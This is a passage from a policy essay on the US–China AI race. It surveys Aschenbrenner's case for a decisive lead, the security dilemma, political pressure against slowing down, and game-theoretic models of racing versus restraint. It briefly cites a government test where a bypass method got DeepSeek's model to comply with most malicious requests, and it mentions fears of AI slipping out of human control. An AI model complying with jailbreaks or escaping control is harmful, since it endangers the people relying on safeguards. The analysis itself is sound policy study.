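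Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that superintelligence could overcome even this obstacle in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He cites the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He supposes that superintelligent systems would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the usual speed, a lead of two or three years would give as large an advantage as the coalition had over Iraq.

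He thinks such a lead could also defeat nuclear deterrence. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for any remaining missiles. He adds that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improved itself fast enough.

This argument is strongest for cyberweapons, which are software that AI is already good at producing. It is much weaker for submarine detection and missile defence, which require building and testing equipment, because AI has so far sped up physical work far less than mathematics and software. An attacker would also need to be nearly certain that the plan would work, since a single missed warhead could destroy a city.

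An economic lead would not necessarily last either. If two equally large economies were growing by 3% a year and AI raised growth in one of them to 30%, which is within the range Aschenbrenner considers plausible, that economy would be about ten times the size of the other after ten years. But if the second country got the same AI two years after the first, the first economy would be only about 1.6 times as large, and the ratio would then stay the same. The gap would keep widening only if the leader stopped its rival from catching up or if its advantage compounded.

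Anthropic thinks an advantage in chips would compound, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. Those gains add to the effect of AI helping with AI research. It is uncertain whether that process can sustain itself, as the estimates by Cunningham and colleagues showed.

### A race without a finish line

Supporters of racing disagree about whether anyone can win for good. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) states that the United States must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The NSCAI had rejected that comparison four years earlier. Anthropic also considers the word "race" misleading, because it expects a continuing contest that neither side conclusively wins.

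Prasad and Welch call this an indefinite race. Their example is the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Each country could respond to the other's new battleships by building more of its own, so neither could win permanently, but each feared being weaker at any moment. In a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finish matters.

Prasad and Welch argue that losing the lead in AI temporarily could be disastrous, even if the race is indefinite and a country that slows down and falls behind can recover. The danger they see is "temporal claustrophobia", a leader's feeling that it is now or never. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders expected their position to get worse. If China caught up in AI but expected to fall behind again, Xi Jinping might decide to move against Taiwan while he could.

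That danger is real, but racing could also cause it. If the United States kept pulling further ahead, China's leaders would have the same reason as Japan's to act before their position worsened. Aschenbrenner accepts that there will be "tremendous" incentives for a first strike as countries approach superintelligence, but he hopes that a large enough American lead would persuade China to negotiate instead.

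### Why a Chinese lead might be worse

The claim that the United States *should* stay ahead depends heavily on what China's government would do with the most powerful AI. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to watch and punish others. Officials can refuse orders, and soldiers can join a revolt. AI could do that work instead, making repression cheaper and the government harder to overthrow. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with obedient robot police could hold power indefinitely.

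Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful about safety. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, but the gap in that test is very large.

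Even so, this supports racing only if racing avoids more danger than it adds. Suppose racing makes Chinese dominance 10 percentage points less likely but makes a catastrophic loss of control over AI 5 points more likely. Racing is then better only if Chinese dominance would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. People who agree about China's government can still disagree about racing because they assign different probabilities to losing control.

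### The security dilemma

A *security dilemma* arises when one country's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, leaving both less secure even if neither wants a conflict. AI is especially likely to cause one because the same chips and models can be used in a hospital or a drone swarm, and a foreign government can't easily tell which use is intended.

China's policy of *military-civil fusion* directs commercial advances in AI to its armed forces. The White House plan recommends that the Pentagon arrange priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. Each policy is a sensible precaution for the country that adopts it, but it also gives the other country a reason to treat civilian data centres as military assets.

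American chip controls have a similar effect. US officials present them as protection against a military rival. According to Fudan University's analysis, three successive administrations treated China as America's most important competitor in AI and restricted its access to technology. Many people in China see this as an attempt to hold their country back.

Chinese commentators interpret even American calls for caution as competitive tactics. Amodei's September proposal also urged tighter chip controls on China. In the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of American AI companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

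China's leaders are also afraid of falling behind. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative in AI" (translation quoted by Chhabra). *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), a report in the official China Daily, describes a national effort to gain a first-mover advantage. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that Chinese defence scholars see AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the American military, but that many worry China's military is behind. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone sharpening a sword while the other side had "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

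These statements are good evidence that China will compete hard in AI, but weaker evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. In the April speech, Xi also called for AI laws and better monitoring of risks (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). The introduction to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2026), a translated article from the PLA's newspaper, warns that the United States may escalate needlessly if it overestimates China's ambitions and may be surprised by China if it underestimates them.

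Fear of cheating makes the dilemma harder to escape by treaty. Aschenbrenner draws a comparison with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built some more would have gained little. If both had agreed to have none, a few hidden warheads would have given one side enormous power. He thinks a halt to AI would be like the second case, because a secret project that got a few months ahead could gain a decisive advantage.

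This is the best argument against a mutual agreement, but it assumes that a lead of a few months would be decisive and that a country could hide a project large enough to gain one. Both assumptions are uncertain, and if either is wrong, cheating is much less attractive.

### Pressure on leaders who have doubts

A president who doubted all of this would still find it hard to slow AI down. Companies have invested enormous sums in data centres because they expect better models and rising sales. A slowdown could lower share prices and lead companies to cancel construction within months, while voters might never notice the disaster it prevented.

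Many companies also lobby for speed. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) concluded that the plan lets the industry move as fast as it likes in the name of global competition. The White House then published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a page of endorsements from technology companies and business groups. Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI companies need, has dismissed AI's risks as overblown.

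Some people supported competition with China because they took the dangers of AI seriously, so lobbying is only part of the explanation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread among American policymakers after ChatGPT appeared. One of the people it credits with laying the groundwork for chip controls, Jason Matheny, had previously researched risks to human survival at Oxford.

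Opponents of almost any AI rule can say that it helps China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that one danger of regulation was that it could slow American industry enough for China to progress faster. The White House plan recommends limiting federal AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium on the grounds that the United States would lose its competitive edge. This argument is much more convincing against a long pause than against a short delay such as a week of extra testing, which would use up little of a lead of several months. But it is hard to disprove, because nobody can measure in advance how much a rule will slow one country relative to another.

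Some of the resistance is to regulation rather than to slowing down. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect established companies from new competitors. He also wrote that he would support a company that chose to slow down because its unreleased models were frightening, and told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

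The weakest part of the argument is the prediction that voters will punish a leader for slowing AI. By September 2026, AI had become a major issue in the midterm elections, and voters in both parties were objecting to data centres' effects on farmland, water and electricity bills. Garekar reports that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act. These voters were not necessarily asking for slower AI research, but a politician could now also lose support by doing too little.

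### No slowdown, or no unilateral slowdown

The weak form of the claim that rivalry prevents a slowdown is that neither government is likely to slow its own companies substantially while it believes the other is racing. The strong form is that no slowdown, even a mutual one, is possible while the rivalry lasts.

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue about people who confuse a negotiated pause with a unilateral one. A supporter proposes that the United States and China negotiate a pause and monitor each other's data centres. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead if America paused alone. The supporter points out that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and that even the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would have to sign.

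The evidence for the weak form comes from what leaders say and do, and it is strong for the US, where Trump, Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have all insisted on staying ahead of China. It is somewhat weaker for China, whose leaders talk about both competition and risk. But the US government has accepted short delays. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The ban applied to finished models, not to training, so it is only modest evidence that the government would slow development.

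Supporters of the strong form of the claim would have to show that inspectors could not detect cheating in time, or that at least one government would prefer a race even to an agreement it could verify. Trump's refusal to slow American companies does not establish either point.

Several of the best-known advocates of staying ahead don't claim that rivalry always rules out slowing AI. Prasad and Welch make an exception if fears about AI's safety become overwhelming. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between evenly matched rivals "fanciful", but he wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could use some of it, for example by delaying for six months at a dangerous moment. He would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The risk in his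 plan is that China would see the lead growing long before it received the offer.

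## What game theory says about a race between two states

Whether the United States and China could agree to slow AI depends partly on how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, it races alone, its rival races alone, or both race. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices, where each side's result depends on what the other does. Analysts can use it to work out what rational players with given preferences would do, but not to discover what governments want. Its main tool is the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

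In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is a race. Many people assume the AI race has this structure, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, links that assumption to the fear that somebody worse will build AGI first. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would rather race than hold back alone. This game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and a race, and trust affects which one the players reach.

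### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. Winning a race is worth 10, losing it is worth −10, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both.

If only one state races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p and otherwise wins. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is p + d, where d is the extra danger that competition creates. If they avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. The expected payoffs are:

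- racing alone: 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p
- holding back against a racer: −10(1 − p) − 100p = −10 − 90p
- both racing: −100(p + d), because the chances of winning and losing cancel out

If its rival holds back, a state gains by racing when 10 − 110p > 3, which means p is below about 6.4%. If its rival races, a state does better by racing too when −100(p + d) > −10 − 90p, which means d is below 0.1(1 − p), or a little under 10 percentage points.

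| p | d | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back against a racer | Both race | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 3 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −7 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 5% | 3 | −1 | −19 | −15 | Assurance game |
| 10% | 10% | 3 | −1 | −19 | −20 | Holding back is always best |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states race and each gets −7, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. In the assurance game, neither state wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the last case, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better by letting its rival win than by racing too.

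When p is low and d is high, the game becomes chicken. If p is 5% and d is 10%, each state would like to be the only one racing (4.5), but if the other races, racing too (−15) is slightly worse than giving way (−14.5). Each state therefore has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop.

The thresholds also depend on how bad a catastrophe would be. If its payoff were −1,000 instead of −100, racing alone would stop being worthwhile once p exceeded 0.7%. If it were −20, only twice as bad as losing, racing alone would be worthwhile until p reached 23%. People who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about which game the states are playing.

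### Models in which racing pays

It is easy to get a prisoner's dilemma by leaving catastrophe out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is a positive number that measures the strength of the rivalry. A state that slows down to improve safety loses security if its rival carries on. The formula contains no cost for losing control of AI, which the paper treats as a future danger, while strategic defeat is an immediate one. Anyone who accepts that ordering will expect a race, but the ordering is exactly what people who favour restraint dispute.

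Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes a catastrophe and still gets a race. Two states are deciding when to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it first. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

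- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, the winner keeps the whole prize, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 100. A state would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than about 1.1, but the leader expects to gain overall only if the prize is worth more than 12.2. For any prize between those values, states race despite expecting a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000, the region would extend to a prize of 112, but states would still race for any prize above about 1.1.

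This happens because the follower's rival is going to deploy anyway, so the follower faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not. In the worked example, that is like setting d to zero and assuming that the rival will certainly race. Racing is then better by 10(1 − p), however bad a catastrophe would be. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, both countries survive if neither attacks, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger each country's reason to wait.

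*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models an earlier stage, when states can still choose whether to start racing. According to Tan, it finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of getting there first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. These results are compatible with Tan's, because fear of catastrophe may stop states from starting a race but do little to stop them near the end of one, when each believes the other is about to deploy.

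Tan's main remedies are to penalise the leader for unsafe deployment and to share the prize. In the example above, the follower would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the leader to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two states together. A state that had nearly won the prize would have little reason to honour a promise to share it, and its rival would know that.

### Models in which restraint is stable

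Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept two premises of the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises also make a race extremely dangerous. If an American project were about to defeat China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack the project's data centres first. If the project were vulnerable to spies, China could instead steal the results and keep up.

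A system that could overpower the world's armies would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control. Katzke and Futerman think AI would have to improve very quickly to give its owner such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient system might let the few people who control it overthrow their own democracy.

They conclude that states face an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. They therefore think an agreement could work without perfect verification.

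The low figure depends on mutual restraint being worth five times as much as racing alone. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would also show restraint. Katzke and Futerman are right that this would still be an assurance game, but an agreement would be much harder to reach. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so much of the argument for a large gap between the two values depends on the risks of war and the concentration of power.

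Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with the payoffs of someone who favours racing and change them in three steps. The numbers show only the order in which a state ranks the outcomes:

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back against a racer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
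| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count risks that would remain even if alignment were solved, including war, misuse, and people gradually handing power to AI systems that behave as intended. These risks lower only the payoff from both states racing, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the value of winning and raise the value of cooperation.

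In the worked example, risk by itself is enough to change the game because it also lowers a state's payoff from racing when the other does not. The tables therefore probably understate how much a serious risk of catastrophe favours restraint. But someone who thinks the risk is small and is confident that the winner could dominate everyone else has no reason to accept the last two steps.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider that certainty unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same. Tan, by contrast, assumes in the model that the rival races.

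### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a moratorium would be in each state's own interest. Each state can either race or pause to make its system as safe as possible. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses can still win. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

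For two equally capable states with fairly little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Assurance game |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

In the worked example, winning is 20 points better than losing and a catastrophe is 90 points worse, so C is 4.5, well within the range for an assurance game. For anyone who considers human extinction more than nine times as bad as the difference between winning and losing, C would be above the top threshold.

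The top threshold exists only because a paused state can beat a racing one. With these settings, the paused state wins about 18% of the time and no catastrophe follows, so pausing lowers the overall risk from 15% to about 12%. If a paused state could never win, pausing would not reduce the risk, and racing would always be the better response to a racer, as in Tan's model. Whether a paused state could plausibly win depends on what the pause involves. A country that keeps its researchers and chips and spends a few months on safety might still win, but one that stops for years against a determined rival probably would not.

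Unequal capabilities make agreement harder. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leading state pauses whatever its rival does, but the trailing state races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Two equal states could keep a mutual pause at any C above 1.6. This counts against the hope, common among advocates of an American lead, that China would be more willing to agree if it were further behind.

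Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, which would bring a stable moratorium closer. They cite open letters, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments set up in 2023 and 2024. These are good evidence that loss of control has become a more prominent subject, but they only weakly support the idea that either government now considers a catastrophe bad enough, or likely enough, to change its policy. They also reveal little about the views of China's leaders.

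### What rivals know about each other

Most proposals for a mutual slowdown would let each side see more of what the other is doing. That makes disaster more likely in one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams have randomly assigned levels of skill, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that it avoids disaster.

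Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The formulas give the following risks of disaster when e is 1 and the range of skill is twice as wide as the range of safety:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
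|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team's skill is public, the leader can see how close its nearest rival is. If the rival is close, the leader gives up safety until competing is no longer worthwhile for the rival. A team that doesn't know any team's skill, including its own, can't tell whether it needs to take that risk, and with only two teams it takes no risk.

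Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk from 33% to 19% when each knows only its own skill, and from 42% to 23% when each also knows the other's. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But if each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can reduce it. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

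The model is pessimistic because no team can decide to stop and a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Each team also chooses only once, so it can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to sacrifice.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously, and more information then makes restraint easier. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The possible equilibria depend on the *hazard*, the rate at which disasters tend to occur in a race:

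- if the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can sustain a race but not permanent pacing
- if it is between the two limits, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium
- if it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing is not

Here g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development, α measures how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β measures how quickly they shrink as its rival improves. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so firms can sustain pacing at a smaller hazard. Fiercer competition (a higher β) widens the range in which either outcome is possible.

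In that middle range, firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. That threat works only if they can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models secret until they deploy them. The longer the delay before deployment, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. In the middle range, if the hazard can never rise above the upper limit, firms can keep to a safe pace only when the delay is short enough.

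The two models differ on the effects of information mainly because their players can do different things with it. Knowing who is ahead encourages players to cut corners in a single race to the finish, whereas finding out promptly whether a rival has broken its word helps to sustain an agreement. An ideal inspection would show whether a state is complying while revealing as little as possible about its capability, though in practice it may be hard to show one without the other.

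Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the pacing equilibrium they describe, a leader that chooses to slow down lets its rival catch up before the two advance together. American politicians would find this hard to accept. A firm might accept it to protect its profits, but a government that sees its lead as protection against conquest probably wouldn't, unless it considered the risk of disaster very high.

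### When governments disagree about the risk

Two governments can end up in a race that neither would choose if they agreed about the risk. Suppose each government thinks that its own project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that its rival's has a 15% chance, and that the risk would be 15% if they both raced.

Each government expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, it expects 4.5 from racing and 3 from restraint. If the rival races, it expects −15 from racing and −23.5 from restraint. Both therefore race, and each expects −15. If they had accepted a shared estimate of 10% for either project, they would have been in the assurance game, where mutual restraint is stable and gives each 3.

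Tan calls this problem the Saviour's Trap. A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's gains an extra reason to deploy first, equal to

cost of catastrophe × (own chance of being safe − rival's chance of being safe)

This extra reason to race grows stronger the worse a catastrophe would be, so the people most afraid of AI may have the strongest motive to race. Tan finds the same reasoning among the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. A racer's belief that it is safer than its rival could be correct. In the US government's test, American models refused far more malicious requests than DeepSeek's did. But if both rivals believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is racing because of a mistake.

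Governments can also agree about the risk and still race, if each misjudges what the other believes. Suppose both put p at 10% and d at 5%, but each thinks the other sees only half that danger. Each will expect the other to race, and in the worked example a government will race if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

In a similar example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it believed the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

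Evidence of the danger could therefore help if both governments trusted it, even before they signed anything. But a rival's warnings are poor evidence, because a state that wanted to get ahead would also tell others to slow down. Some Chinese commentators already interpret American calls for caution as an attempt to get ahead. A warning would be more convincing if the government issuing it also made a sacrifice, such as delaying its own project.

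### Applying the models to real governments

The payoffs in these models are assumptions, and nobody has measured how American or Chinese leaders would rank the outcomes. Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma at a 5% risk but an assurance game at 10%. Expert estimates vary by more than that. Roussel and colleagues cite median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and an older survey in which AI experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The models therefore can't establish whether the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

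Each state also contains many players with different interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make short-term gains more attractive than what would be best for the country over decades. A company may profit from a race that makes its country less safe. Officials who run a military AI programme may lose their jobs if it stops. Their payoffs differ from those the models assign to "the United States" or "China", and an agreement has to hold despite these differences.

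Most models of states also allow only one decision between two extremes. Real governments can slow down a little, see what happens, and then slow down further or speed up again. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. They expect this choice to be best only in a narrow range of circumstances, but nobody has yet shown how wide that range would be for two states.

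Even if the United States and China are in an assurance game, two rational governments could end up in either of its equilibria, a race or mutual restraint. Which one they reach depends on matters that game theory models mostly take as given, such as what each government expects the other to do and how soon it would find out if it was wrong.

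## The case that the race is overstated or can be avoided

Game theory shows that two governments can end up racing because of what each expects of the other, so it matters whether American expectations of China are correct. Critics of the race argument doubt that China's government is pursuing superintelligence, and they worry that talk of a race could prompt it to start. They also point out that states have given up powerful technologies before.

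### Whether China wants what America fears

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled" in an interview with Hass (*Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, 2026). He meant that its leaders take AI very seriously, but as a tool for factories, hospitals and government offices, much as they once treated computers and the internet. Chan's *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, March 2026) describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper to run, to get people around the world to adopt them, and to put them into cars, phones and robots.

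China's official plans put little emphasis on AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", which sounds less like a turning point in history.

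A government could leave its real aims out of its plans, so spending is better evidence. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a congressional committee, reports that Alibaba intends to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A state effort to build AGI would probably need to gather the country's scarce chips into one large project, and China's government has not done this. When the United States relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing restricted imports of them to protect Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought its survival depended on building it first, would probably have bought every chip it could.

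However, export controls and smaller budgets limit what Chinese companies can spend, so low spending doesn't necessarily mean low ambition. Chan names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who do talk about AGI, and others have joined them since. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

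Chan's own testimony also includes evidence of a race. It describes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make China self-sufficient in chips, and long-standing military interest in AI. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Chan called the US–China contest arguably a bigger race than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic (Chan 2026, *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*). David Edelman, a former Obama adviser who appeared with Chan on the June podcast, thinks both countries use the idea of a race for their own purposes, but that it is more "baked into the dynamic in China" and more of an after-the-fact justification for policy in the United States.

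Together, this is fairly good evidence that China's government was not running a crash programme to build superintelligence in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what the government would do if it became convinced that an American company was close to building it. Chinese companies could also reach superintelligence without a crash programme, by continuing to follow the leading American models.

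### Chinese rules and a warning in Qiushi

China regulates its AI companies, though people who oppose regulating American ones often assume it doesn't. In 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation" (quoted by Mateusz). But since August 2023 China has required companies to assess the security of many generative AI services and register their algorithms before offering them to the public. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers, including AI escaping human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

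The 2023 rules show that Beijing will make companies wait before they release a product. But the rules are weak evidence that Beijing would limit the training of more capable models, because they exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, and many of their provisions are about political content.

A more striking sign of concern came in November 2026, when 青原 (2026) warned in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control. In the essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 also wrote that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who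 adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

The essay calls for innovation and risk control to advance together, by speeding up risk control rather than slowing innovation. It proposes developing and sharing better tools for spotting dangerous behaviour, tracing software flaws and detecting fakes, while leaving industry room to experiment. It says that export controls and exclusive clubs, which it blames on "individual countries", have destroyed trust between the great powers. Since a broad agreement is unlikely soon, it suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

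The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese leaders can't understand the danger or would never discuss it. But a government can fear losing control of AI and still race, as several American AI companies have done. China's chip programme and the essay's criticism of export controls suggest that Beijing would resist any slowdown that locked in an American lead.

### Leads that leak away

Even if both governments wanted superintelligence, getting ahead might not be worth much. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal and national security site Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the United States could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable China. In their view, American officials should say so openly if this is what they mean by winning, because otherwise there is no point at which either country has won.

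Some supporters of competition, including Anthropic, accept that there is no finish line. Arbel and Tokson's more distinctive claim is that a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rival. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and so where to direct their research, and DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leader's. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

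If Arbel and Tokson are right, slower AI progress in the United States would also slow progress in China somewhat, at least while Chinese companies are learning from American ones. This weakens the common assumption that China would carry on at the same speed. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, calls that assumption "complete BS" in *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, an interview with Lindsay. His dismissal is too strong, because Chinese companies also make their own discoveries, such as DeepSeek's efficient designs.

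Some technologies spread slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where a few countries have stayed ahead for decades because the manufacturing skills are hard to copy. AI depends both on skills like these and on knowledge that is easier to copy, so an American lead in computing power could last much longer than a lead in training methods.

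Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for their argument because it might turn a lead of months into a much larger one. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish and progress to run into limits on hardware and electricity, so they conclude that a rival would soon catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. China might do well under such limits, since by Chan's account it has added as much generating capacity in four years as the entire American grid has. But their conclusion assumes the leader could do nothing decisive before the rival caught up. It also depends on their forecast of diminishing returns, and current evidence leaves open how long AI could keep speeding up its own development.

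They argue separately that nobody should build superintelligence before knowing how to control it, whoever is ahead. That is a reason to stop even if a lead would last, though not for someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved.

### How companies sold the race

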